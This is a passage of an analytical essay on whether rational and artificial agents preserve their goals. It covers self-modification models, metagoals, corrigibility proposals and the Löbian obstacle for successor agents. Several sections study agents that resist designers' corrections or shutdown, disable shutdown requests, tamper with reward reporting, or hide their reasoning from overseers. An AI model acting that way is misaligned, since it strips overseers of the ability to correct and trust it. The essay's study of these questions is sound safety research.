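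The choice between pressing the button and giving up the wall is harder to deal with in this way. Suppose Marian looks at the street from across the road and sees that blue would clash with the house next door. If she gives up her goal for this reason, she seems sensible. Now suppose she has no doubts about blue, but she notices that she isn't going to get up to press the button, so she stops wanting to paint the wall. She has also become coherent, but she has reasoned backwards. People normally work out what to do from what they want, and she has let her failure to act determine what she wants.

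If Marian has made a mistake, Southan and colleagues could say that she was careless about her ends, so means-rationality still permits what she did. But one could also hold that means-rationality includes reasoning correctly from ends to means. On that view, a person can violate means-rationality by dropping a goal merely because she isn't taking the means to it. This would be a small exception to Southan and colleagues' conclusion. It wouldn't apply to Ronya, because failing to eat some cake isn't why she drops her goal. She could simply have grown tired of it.

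The symmetry objection therefore clarifies the word "permits" more than it refutes the timing problem. The wide-scope requirement permits Ronya to drop her goal only in the sense that she doesn't break that requirement by dropping it. She might still break another requirement, or have overwhelming reason to keep the goal.

### Whose goal goes unachieved

Another objection concerns how to count Ronya's failures. On Monday night she can reason that someone will present her with cake tomorrow. If she keeps her goal, she will eat the cake and have no failures. If she abandons the goal, she won't eat it and will have one failure. By the goal she has on Monday, she should therefore keep it.

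Southan and colleagues would count no failures in either case. If Ronya abandons her goal and then declines the cake, she fails to achieve *the* goal, but it is no longer *her* goal. Their paper discusses a *goal-first objection*, which in these terms says that the goal should come first. Ronya wanted to eat the cake, and her ceasing to want it doesn't alter whether that happens.

Some agents would have a further reason to keep applying the old standard. If Gandhi believes that killing is wrong whatever anyone wants, he can object to becoming a killer even though his later self won't mind. A goal may also be good for the person who has it. Suppose the last human on earth wants to have consistent values, then decides that consistency doesn't matter. If consistent values made her life go better, she has made a mistake about her own good. But that isn't a mistake of means-rationality, and someone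 who defends goal preservation for all intelligent agents can't assume that they all have moral beliefs or a well-being that can go up or down, since an artificial agent might have neither.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a goal keeps some authority after the agent has dropped it, but the objector doesn't need to think that. On Monday night Ronya still has the goal, and the question is what she should do then. She can use the goal to decide on Monday without giving it any authority over what she decides on Tuesday. Decision theorists face a related choice when they specify whether an agent evaluates the future by its present utility function or by a later one.

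Whether Ronya's present goal counts against abandoning it depends on what she wants. Parfit observed that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A person who wants to go swimming when the moon rises may want this only if she will still feel like swimming then. If she loses the desire before then, she misses nothing she wanted by not swimming. Most people's interest in cake is like this. Ronya probably wants to eat tomorrow's cake only if she will want it tomorrow. Judged by that goal, abandoning it leads to no failure.

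Gandhi, by contrast, wants people to live whether or not he continues to care about it. If he took the pill, the deaths that followed would be what he now wants to prevent. The nobleman's wish to help the peasants is also unconditional, which is why he takes such trouble over the document. Marian's goal could be of either kind. She may not mind losing interest in painting the wall if it's a hobby, but she probably does mind if she promised her late father a blue wall.

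Ronya's case may seem to support the timing problem more strongly than it does, because readers will naturally assume that her goal is conditional. For an agent with an unconditional goal, losing the goal is a step towards an outcome it now wants to avoid. The agent can still escape Broome's requirement by giving the goal up at once, before it has to intend any means of keeping it. But it can't justify this on the grounds that the goal won't matter to it later, because its present goal isn't about what will matter to it later.

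### Whether keeping a goal is part of having one

Some critics think that an agent that can drop a goal so easily never really had it. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, two computer scientists who wanted to specify how an artificial agent should balance its beliefs, goals and actions, built persistence into a definition. In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), an agent *x* has a *persistent goal* that *p* if three things are true:

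- *x* has the goal that *p* be true later.
- *x* believes that *p* is not true now.
- Before *x* drops the goal, *x* will come to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

In symbols, with □ for "always" and ¬ for "not":

P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*)]

BEFORE[*a*, *b*] means that *a* comes true before *b* does. Cohen and Levesque call an agent with such a goal fanatically committed, because it will drop the goal only once it believes that it has succeeded or never will. They also define a weaker kind of commitment, relative to a condition *q*, which the agent may also drop if it comes to believe that *q* is false. For example, Marian might be committed to painting the wall relative to her sister coming to stay, and give up if her sister cancels.

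Suppose Marian wakes up on the first day, still believes that she can paint the wall, and loses interest anyway. She then never had a persistent goal of painting it, because the last part of the definition was false all along. She doesn't fit the definition, but she hasn't violated a requirement. Nobody could have known whether she fitted it just by examining her state of mind the evening before, since the definition is partly about what she will do later. If having a goal *means* having a persistent one, then it is trivially true that agents keep their goals until they think they have succeeded or can't. But this gives an agent no reason to keep a goal, and it leaves open how many agents have such goals.

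The definition doesn't even prevent Marian from letting her goal lapse. Once she has decided not to press the button, she can predict that she will lose interest and that the wall will never be blue. She then believes her goal will never be achieved, and this is one of the beliefs that allow a fanatically committed agent to give up. Cohen and Levesque don't require the obstacle to be somebody else's doing. To prevent this, one would have to add that she must not cause the failure by neglecting the goal. That condition is very close to the means-rationality requirement that the definition was supposed to explain.

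Their framework raises another problem for Marian. They assume that an agent's goals must be compatible with its beliefs, so an agent can't have the goal that *p* be true later while believing that *p* will never be true. Once Marian is sure that she won't press the button, she can no longer have the goal of a blue wall in their sense. Bratman similarly holds that a rational person does not intend what she believes she cannot do. So if Marian calmly paints all day, still aiming at a finished wall while certain that there will never be one, she may be confused whether or not rationality requires her to take the means to her goals. She is coherent only if she hasn't thought about the button or is painting just for pleasure.

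Another reply is that desire connects having a goal to keeping it. If an employee tells her manager that finishing a report is one of her goals, but she has no desire to finish it, the manager might reasonably say that it isn't really a goal. On this view, to have a goal is to be in a state that leads one to choose whatever seems likely to achieve it. The same state will lead an agent to reject the idea of abandoning the goal, because the agent can see that the goal would then go unachieved. An agent that drops a goal with complete indifference must have lacked that state.

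This goes too far if it means that nobody can drop a real goal. The chess player wanted to become a master, practised for hours and turned down invitations in order to play in tournaments. His desire guided his choices until it faded. But the reply is more persuasive about deliberate abandonment. If Ronya unconditionally wants to eat tomorrow's cake and wants nothing that conflicts with it, it is hard to see what could lead her to give up the goal on purpose. Perhaps she would like to lose weight, but then she gives up one goal for another. Perhaps the goal just disappears, but then she doesn't decide to abandon it. Southan and colleagues don't have to explain why she would, since they claim only that dropping a goal wouldn't be irrational if it happened, but anyone who wants to know whether an agent will deliberately change its goals needs an explanation.

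### Changing one's mind and changing oneself

Much of the disagreement comes from two ways of understanding a goal. The timing problem treats it as an end that the agent intends to bring about. People can revoke an intention, normally by deciding to. Broome's requirement and its rivals are about intentions, and they allow the agent to give up the end. But by a goal, Omohundro and Bostrom mainly mean whatever makes an agent prefer some outcomes to others. People can't usually get rid of a deep concern just by deciding to. Gandhi could revoke his intention to lead a march this afternoon, but he would have to take the pill to stop caring about human life.

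Taking the pill is an action he would have to choose while he still cared about the deaths it would cause, because the pill is how he would stop caring. An artificial agent that could change its final goals only by rewriting part of its own program would be in the same position. It would still have its old goals while deciding whether to make the change and while making it.

The timing problem is therefore strongest where an agent can give up an end simply by ceasing to intend it, and weakest in cases of deliberate self-modification, the cases Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. Even there, an agent that modified itself would not always be irrational. It might have a second goal that the change served better. And if it cares about an outcome but does not yet intend to bring it about, Broome's requirement does not apply, because it applies only to agents that already have an intention. To criticise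 such an agent, one has to argue that it chose an option it expected to be worse by its own standards, which is a criticism about preference and choice rather than intention.

Even if Southan and colleagues are right about every case, that doesn't refute the claim they reject, which is about what rational agents will *tend* to do. An agent can have a strong tendency to do something that rationality doesn't strictly require. Clara could coherently have given up her intention to see the dentist, but anyone who knew how much her tooth hurt would have expected her to go. Similarly, intelligent agents could commonly keep their goals because doing so is useful, even if dropping a goal would not be irrational. The conclusion of the argument about Gandhi's pill was only that an agent usually has *a* reason to keep its goals. The timing problem doesn't undermine that conclusion, but it does undermine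 the stronger idea that an agent could not give up a final goal and still be perfectly rational.

An agent may also keep its goals for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. Its designers may have made them impossible to alter, or it may care about things as people do, in the way that Gandhi cares about life. These reasons could support a prediction that a particular kind of artificial agent would resist having its goals changed, but the prediction would depend on how that agent was built and trained. Omohundro and Bostrom hoped to say something about almost any intelligent agent, including one quite unlike those that exist now. Researchers have recently reported that some language models resist attempts to change their values, which is evidence about how such systems behave, not about what rationality requires of them.

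## A utility maximiser that can rewrite itself

Whether an agent decides to rewrite its final goal depends on how it scores a future in which it has a different one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, modelled this decision mathematically and compared three ways of scoring. One makes the agent keep its goal, another makes it discard the goal at the first opportunity, and the third makes it indifferent to changing it.

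### The model

At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation, called a *percept*, from its environment. Its *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of actions and percepts. Its utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. A score *n* steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later scores count for less. The agent also has beliefs about how likely each percept is after each action.

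To allow for self-modification, Everitt and colleagues split each action into two parts. One part affects the world, and the other chooses either the policy or the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. An agent can stay unchanged by choosing the one it already has. The model lets agents make any change at any time, which exaggerates what real agents could do. But if such an agent would avoid harmful changes, a more limited agent of the same kind should avoid them too.

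Two assumptions limit the effects of rewriting. The utility function scores only what happens in the world, so rewriting does not directly raise or lower utility. Percepts depend only on what the agent does in the world, so rewriting does not directly change them either.

In one of their examples, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, and its utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. It discovers that a bug also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Its designers wanted it to look for good moves, but it can now get a perfect score without playing well.

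### Three ways to score the future

Write *u*ₜ for the agent's utility function at step *t*, π for its present policy, and πₜ₊₁ for the policy it chooses for the next step. Let *h* be the history once the step is over, and let V(*h*, π) be the value of following π from then on. E means the average over the percepts the agent might receive. The value Q of an action is then one of the following:

- *Hedonistic:* Q = E[*u*ₜ₊₁(*h*) + γV(*h*, π)]. The agent scores each step by the utility function it will have just after that step.
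- *Ignorant:* Q = E[*u*ₜ(*h*) + γV(*h*, π)]. The agent scores every step by its present function, and predicts its later actions as if it would follow its present policy whatever it did to itself.
- *Realistic:* Q = E[*u*ₜ(*h*) + γV(*h*, πₜ₊₁)]. The agent scores every step by its present function, and predicts that it will follow the policy it is now choosing.

Suppose an agent has two days to make paperclips. A day of making them scores 0.5, a day without them scores 0, and the most that any day could score is 1. On day one the agent makes paperclips, and it can also adopt a utility function that always returns 1. If it does, it will make nothing on day two. Ignoring discounting, the totals are:

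| How the agent scores the two days | Keeps its goal | Rewrites its goal |
|---|---|---|
| By its present function, predicting its later conduct correctly (realistic) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| By its present function, ignoring the effect on its later conduct (ignorant) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Day two by whichever function it then has (hedonistic) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |

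On a strict reading of the hedonistic formula, rewriting scores 2, because the new function also applies to the day the agent adopts it. Either way, the hedonistic agent prefers to rewrite.

The agent protects its goal only if it has foresight and judges the future by the utility function it has now. If it uses its present function but lacks foresight, it is indifferent between the two options. If it has foresight but uses the later function, it rewrites its goal, because it will score 1 on day two whether or not it makes anything. The main assumption is therefore that the agent uses its present function.

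### A theorem for each agent

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt the constant function at every step. Each step then scores 1, so the total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no history can score more. After the change, the agent has no reason to prefer one action in the world to another, except perhaps to stay in existence and prevent anyone from restoring the old function. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might be hard to stop.

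The ignorant agent predicts all its later actions from its present policy, so it assigns the same value to two actions that do the same thing in the world, even if they install different successors. It might therefore make itself useless without meaning to, as a Mars rover might damage its computer by driving into a rock.

A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only adopt policies that also act optimally by its original utility function. To prove this, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a successor policy that would act worse than the original after some percept. The agent believes every percept has some chance of occurring, so the successor has a lower expected score than the original, and an agent that chooses optimally will not install it. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

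The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The theorem also covers only situations the agent can reach through its own choices, so a successor might play badly from a chess position it would never get into.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that agents will not choose to modify their utility functions under some usual assumptions. But he assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defends this by asking why an agent would make the effort for no improvement. The assumption is reasonable, but it hides the difference between realistic and ignorant agents, because the ignorant paperclip maker scores both options at 1 and so would also keep its goal under it. Everitt and colleagues let agents break ties in any way, and show that *every* optimal policy for a realistic agent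 is safe in the theorem's sense.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem makes Omohundro's informal argument for goal preservation precise, but it doesn't prove its main assumption. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function because they assume this function captures what the agent's designers wanted. They then call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. This gives designers a good reason to build realistic agents, but it doesn't show that a hedonistic agent is irrational.

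One could also say that the hedonistic agent keeps its real goal. On this view, it pursues a high score all along, and paperclips mattered only while they produced one. Adopting the constant function is an excellent means to that same end. So to say whether an agent has preserved its final goal, we have to know whether the goal is what its utility function describes or the high score itself.

Other formal work assumes that goals are stable. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for example, makes what it calls the standard assumption that agents are certain their utilities won't change. An argument that relies on this assumption can't be evidence that agents would protect their goals.

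The theorem has gaps even for realistic agents. The chess player won't replace its utility function, but it might tamper with the program that reports the state of the board, so that it always seems to be winning. The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do. Theories that assume unlimited computing power have trouble representing self-improvement at all. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds it unclear how reflective AIXI, an idealised learner that can reason about agents like itself, would treat recursive self-improvement.

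A realistic agent also protects goals that its designers would like to change. If they made a mistake in the original utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learned about their values, the agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring. Occasionally trying unpromising actions can reveal mistakes, but each trial lowers expected utility according to the agent's present beliefs, so the agent has a reason to delete the code that produces these trials.

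### Mistakes that grow and mistakes that stay the same size

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent always chooses the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) ask what happens if it chooses slightly worse actions. They define an *ε-optimiser* as an agent whose choice has an expected discounted value at most ε below that of the best choice.

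Suppose that at step 1 such an agent installs a successor that will do badly at step *t*. A loss of δ from step *t* onwards is only γᵗ⁻¹δ when discounted back to step 1, so the agent can accept an expected loss as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. This limit grows exponentially with *t*, up to 1/(1 − γ), the most the agent could have gained from step *t* onwards.

For example, if γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, an agent can gain at most 10 from any step onwards. By step 22 the loss could be about 0.9, and by step 45 it could be the full 10. If the agent could not rewrite itself, and its choices always stayed within 0.1 of the best, it would still be within 0.1 at step 45. These are worst cases, but Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to them. Setting ε to 0 gives the theorem about realistic agents again.

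Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers discount step 45 as heavily as the agent does, they have lost at most 0.1 by their own standard. But designers may use discounting only because the distant future is hard to compute, and then the agent could come to behave in ways they would hate.

Imperfect knowledge, by contrast, causes a loss whose limit doesn't grow with time. Suppose an agent always chooses perfectly by its own utility function, but the function is wrong by up to ε at each step. Tětek and colleagues show that the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, whether or not it can rewrite itself. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.2. The agent installs only successors that do equally well by the same mistaken function, so rewriting itself preserves the error but doesn't increase it. They prove similar results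 for mistaken beliefs and for an agent that discounts too steeply.

They don't claim that imperfect agents will actually deteriorate this fast. Their model sets a fixed limit on each error and leaves out people who might step in to correct the agent. They also leave open whether an agent that knew how unreliable it was would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. It might be, but it could also misjudge its own reliability.

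Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) argue in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* that changes which improve an agent's performance can undermine its ability to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to correction. If an agent can expand without limit the range of patterns it can fit, a finite number of corrections may no longer carry over to new cases. Such an agent could keep the goal of doing what its designers want but lose the ability to learn what that is.

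### Goals that govern goal change

One response is to give the agent a goal about how its other goals may change. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, calls this a *metagoal*. He doubts that designers could protect an advanced system's goals by making part of the system unalterable, because the rest of the system would work around it. He prefers a system that tries to slow changes to its own goals.

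Let *G*(*t*) be the system's goals at time *t*, and let *d* measure the distance between two sets of goals. Goertzel's simplest metagoal requires that

*d*(*G*(*t* + *N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* · *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t* − *N*)),

where *N* is a fixed interval and *c* is less than 1. Each change must be smaller than the previous one by at least this factor. If *c* is one half and the first change has size 1, later changes must be smaller than 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The goals can then never move further than 2 from where they began. Goertzel connects this to the contraction mapping theorem, by which repeatedly applying any function that shrinks distances in this way leads to a single fixed point. He expects random events to keep disturbing a real system, so that its goals would go on fluctuating slightly.

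If the goals stay the same for one interval, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0, and the next interval cannot satisfy it because no distance is less than 0. Replacing "less than" with "at most" solves this, but then a system whose goals stay the same for one interval may never change them again. The rule also restricts only how far the goals move, not their direction. A large change at the start permits large changes afterwards, and a series of small changes could still all be for the worse.

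Goertzel also considers systems that can change the metagoal, or even the measure of distance. Each new metagoal or measure must then also stay close to the old one, as judged by the old measure. But a system might come to regard two very different goals as close, and then move from one to the other without breaking its current rule. He lists ways the approach could fail, including a badly chosen measure, an environment too chaotic for the metagoal to control, rare catastrophic events, and a gradual loss of the metagoal's influence. He only sketches his proofs, and Everitt and colleagues' theorem can't complete them, because it assumes that the utility function doesn't depend on self-modification, while a metagoal has to.

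In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) makes a more exact proposal for a narrower problem. He wants an agent to accept changes that its designers send through an approved channel, without performing any worse before the changes arrive. Suppose a robot is heading for a target. The direct route is worth 10 if the robot ignores requests to shut down and 5 if it obeys them. A detour to disable the requests is worth 9 either way. If the robot is free to ignore requests, it takes the direct route and ignores them. If its designers forbid this, it takes the detour.

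Hudson removes both incentives in three steps:

1. The agent cares only about the score of its present action. That score is a prediction of how well the action would serve the original goal in the long run, so the agent still acts with the future in mind.
2. The agent can refuse any update at no cost. It then has no reason to take a costly detour to prevent one.
3. The agent scores every action *as if* it would refuse updates, and gets a small bonus for accepting them.

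The direct route now scores 10 and the detour 9, plus the bonus on either route if the robot accepts requests. So the robot takes the direct route and accepts them. Hudson proves that this works for any goal that places no value on which goals the agent has, provided that an action has the same results whichever goal is behind it. The proof would not cover Gandhi's wish not to become a murderous person. In Hudson's experiments, the method worked in simple grid worlds, and a version written into the prompt made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid being shut down.

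The proposal doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because the choice of a successor matters in the theorem's formula only through the term γV, and Hudson sets γ to 0. An agent that gives no weight to later steps has no reason of this kind to care what its successor wants. It can foresee the future without having an interest in its own persistence, a possibility often missing from informal arguments for goal preservation.

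Agents may also refine their goals by thinking about them more carefully, as the nobleman may have done if he came to favour schools over small plots. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models this process and requires an agent to value an option now as much as it expects to value it after more thought. If the nobleman were sure that more thought would lead him to value an option more highly, he should value it more highly now. The paperclip maker's rewrite is not a refinement of this kind, because the paperclip maker knows in advance that its score for an idle day would rise from 0 to 1.

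When a change affects the standard of judgement, the old standard must remain available for comparison. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) suggests that a system able to copy itself could test some changes on an isolated copy, then evaluate them from its earlier point of view. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise says the required standards should be testable independently of the rule being revised. It adds that researchers must distinguish unauthorised drift from changes people have approved, which no measure of distance between goals can do alone.

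### Rewriting to win the toxin prize

In Everitt and colleagues' model, a realistic agent gains nothing from being able to rewrite itself, because it could do equally well by keeping its original policy. The toxin puzzle is different because the billionaire pays for a state of mind. If his scanner reads the agent's program, the payment depends on how the agent has changed itself, which violates the model's assumption that percepts don't depend on self-modification.

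Suppose the billionaire drops his rule against causal binding. Let the money be worth 10 and the illness cost 1.

| What the agent does before midnight | What it would do the next day | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves its program alone | Leave the vial alone | 0 |
| Installs a policy of drinking, and of not rewriting itself until it has drunk | Drink | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Installs a policy of drinking, but keeps a routine that chooses the best policy afresh each morning | Replace the policy and leave the vial alone | 0, if the scanner also reads the routine |

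In the last case, the agent can still make the choice it meant to rule out. In the morning, the routine compares drinking, worth −1, with not drinking, worth 0. A scanner that read only the installed policy would pay out by mistake, since the program as a whole would not drink. To win honestly, the agent must also disable the routine and anything that could restore it.

The agent could instead rewrite its utility function to value drinking the toxin that afternoon more than avoiding the illness. A realistic agent then doesn't need a lock, because it will protect its new goal as it would normally have protected the old one. But it has to choose the new function carefully, because an agent that valued drinking toxin in general might drink it every day.

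Either method would win the money, but only by causal binding. Ferrero (2010) points out in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* that a person who acts on an earlier decision is in rational control of what she does. An agent with a locked policy and its old utility function is more like Ulysses, because its program makes it drink even though drinking is worse by its own standard. An agent with a new utility function has a reason to drink in the afternoon, but only because it has changed one of its goals. It has secured its plan by giving up some of the goal stability that the plan might have been expected to protect.

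### Rules that an agent would not replace

An agent could also replace the rule it uses to make all its decisions. Brian Skyrms asked in 1982 when a decision rule would recommend itself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, spells out the idea using *comprehensive strategies*, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem an agent could face. A rule is *self-recommending* if the strategy its followers carry out is among those the rule ranks highest.

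Any sensible decision rule will recommend a different strategy to some agents. Someone who now cares only about happiness, but expects to care only about money later, would prefer to keep promoting happiness than to maximise expected utility by her later values. The problem comes from the change in her values, so it is no criticism of the rule of maximising expected utility. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect their utilities to stay the same, expect to update their beliefs properly, and are practically certain to follow the rule.

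Standard decision theory can fail even for utility maximisers. In a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece makes her better off, since one piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could rewrite herself at the start to stop after 100 pieces, she would get almost 1.

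Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve needs a way to bind herself, and that her rule is not at fault. Meacham disagrees. The power to bind herself would give Eve extra options, and so a different decision problem. The fact that she would be fine in that problem doesn't justify a rule that leads her to disaster in this one. The rule would be defensible if every rule led to disaster for agents who can't bind themselves, but some rules don't.

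His example is *cohesive decision theory*, which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do. It scores a comprehensive strategy *S* as

CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) · *iu*(*w*),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes *w*, *ic* is the agent's initial degree of belief in each outcome given the strategy, and *iu* is its initial utility. The agent then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present situation. The rule lets Eve stop after a large finite number of pieces, even though she has no ropes and has made no resolution. By the same reasoning, someone who has the billionaire's money should drink the toxin, since she would have bound herself to drink it in order to win.

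Meacham admits that his rule has strange results. By this rule, an alcoholic should go to a bar he enjoys even if he expects to start drinking there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. Another strange result arises in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One box always holds a thousand dollars, and the other holds a million only if a reliable predictor expects the player to take that box alone. Under standard decision theory, a player who can see the money should take both boxes, so people who follow it usually find only the thousand. Under the evidential version of Meacham's rule, players should leave the thousand behind, and those who follow it usually find the million.

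An agent that foresaw this game might well rewrite itself to leave the thousand. But the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon gives the million to agents who are disposed to take both boxes. An agent that expected to meet this demon would rewrite itself to take both. The rule an agent would keep therefore depends partly on which predictor it expects to meet.

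The cohesive decision theory formula above uses initial utilities, so it implies that Gandhi should still take the antidote after swallowing the pill, because being cured best serves the values he started with. Meacham also gives a version that uses the agent's current utilities, and under that version Gandhi should refuse. Both versions can require an agent to keep to a plan when its values stay the same, but only the one with initial utilities can require it to act on a goal it no longer has. The changed Gandhi would have a reason to delete that version from his program if he could, since following it would lead him to prevent the killings he now wants.

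## A program that must approve its successor

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps its goal because it can work out what every possible successor would do. But an agent that replaces itself usually wants a successor that reasons better than it does, and it can't predict all the actions of a better reasoner. If it could, it would already reason as well. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the *Vingean principle*. So even if an agent wants to keep its goal, because a successor that shared the goal would usually do more to achieve it, the agent still needs some reason to trust a successor it can't predict.

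People manage without such predictions. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* describes a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player can't know what its further thoughts will be, but it wouldn't bother if it expected them to aim at losing. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov either. *Vingean reflection* explains that they had good grounds to believe it would try to win because they knew how it searched through possible games. Similarly, Clara decided on Monday to wait until Friday to choose a route across town, because she expected to choose sensibly.

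### Acting only on proof

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) stated the problem precisely. They wanted to describe agents that "tile", meaning that each agent approves the construction of successors much like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In their model, an agent acts only if it can prove in its formal theory that the act serves its goal. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference, precise enough for a machine to check every proof.

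Suppose program A runs a hospital's drug dispenser. Its goal is that no patient ever receives a dangerous dose, and within that limit it fills as many prescriptions as it can. It gives a dose only if its theory T proves that the dose is safe, and otherwise does nothing. A could hand over to program B, which applies the same test using the same theory but finds proofs much faster. Installing B is itself an act, so A must first prove that it is safe. It would naturally reason as follows:

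1. B will give a dose only if T proves that the dose is safe.
2. If T proves that a dose is safe, then it is safe.
3. So B will give only safe doses.

A can establish step 1 by reading B's program, without working out which doses B will give. Step 2 is the claim that T is *sound* about doses, meaning that whatever T proves about them is true. Since A acts only on what T proves, it needs a proof of step 2 in T itself.

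### Why the theory cannot prove its own soundness

Write Prov(*P*) for "T proves *P*". To prove that it is sound about everything, T would have to prove Prov(*P*) → *P* for every sentence *P*. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, gives a short argument that no consistent theory can do this if it contains basic arithmetic. With arithmetic, one can encode statements about T's proofs as statements about numbers, and construct a sentence γ that is true exactly if T doesn't prove it. The argument then runs:

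1. By construction, T proves that γ is equivalent to not-Prov(γ).
2. Suppose T proves its own soundness. Then it proves Prov(γ) → γ.
3. From step 1, T also proves Prov(γ) → not-γ.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give a proof in T of not-Prov(γ).
5. By step 1, T therefore proves γ.
6. Whenever T proves a sentence, it can also prove that it does, because a proof is something one can check by arithmetic. So T proves Prov(γ), which contradicts step 4.

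T is therefore inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that a lethal dose is safe.

But A has no need to trust T about sentences as odd as γ. It would be enough to prove that T is sound about doses. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules out this more modest hope. For any sentence *P*:

If T proves Prov(*P*) → *P*, then T proves *P*.

In plain words, T can prove "if T proves *P*, then *P* is true" only where it can prove *P* anyway. The proof uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if T proves *L*, then *P*":

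1. By construction, T proves that *L* is equivalent to Prov(*L*) → *P*.
2. T can therefore prove that if it proves *L*, it also proves Prov(*L*) → *P*.
3. T can also prove that if it proves *L*, it proves Prov(*L*).
4. Combining steps 2 and 3, T proves Prov(*L*) → Prov(*P*).
5. Suppose that T proves Prov(*P*) → *P*. With step 4, it then proves Prov(*L*) → *P*.
6. By step 1, T therefore proves *L*, and so it also proves Prov(*L*).
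7. From steps 5 and 6, T proves *P*.

Now let *P* be the sentence that ten times the usual dose of morphine is safe for a certain patient. Suppose A could prove in T that if T proves *P*, then *P* is true. T would then prove *P*. The same argument applies to every other dose, so T would prove them all safe. So if T is trustworthy, A cannot prove in T that it is trustworthy about doses.

Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*. A's standard excludes even B, which has the same goal and theory as A and applies the same test. This is a greater loss than excluding only changes that are safe but hard to prove safe, which would be a reasonable sacrifice for caution. The standard may also exclude A's own later self. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that treats future versions of itself as an ordinary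 part of its environment, so it needs as much proof to leave itself running as to install a successor.

### Successors that trust less

The simplest workaround is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be an ordinary theory, and let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms that T₀ is sound, meaning that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₁ can be consistent because these axioms concern the soundness of T₀, not of T₁. An agent using T₁ can then approve a successor that uses T₀. In the same way, T₂ adds the soundness of T₁, and T₃ adds the soundness of T₂.

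| Program | Theory it uses | Theory its successor may use |
|---|---|---|
| Original | T₃ | T₂ |
| First replacement | T₂ | T₁ |
| Second replacement | T₁ | T₀ |
| Third replacement | T₀ | None of these |

Each program can be faster than the one before and have the same goal, but it can prove less about which reasoning is reliable. After three replacements, the program can't approve another by this method. Starting with T₁₀₀ would allow a hundred replacements, so a program that replaced itself daily would run out after a hundred days.

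*A simple model of the loebstacle* instead considers a series of agents that all reason from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Each agent can continue, quit or explode, and a sensible series would continue indefinitely. The agents look for proofs that an act will yield at least a certain utility, trying higher utilities first. Whether one agent can trust the next may depend on which proofs the next one looks for first. The earlier agent can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, so it can't rule out that its successor will find a spurious proof in favour of exploding. In this model, agents with identical theories can succeed only by arranging their searches so that Löb's theorem works in their favour. By that theorem, if the theory proves that a good outcome would follow from the existence of a proof of it, then the theory also proves the good outcome.

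### Putting a task off for ever

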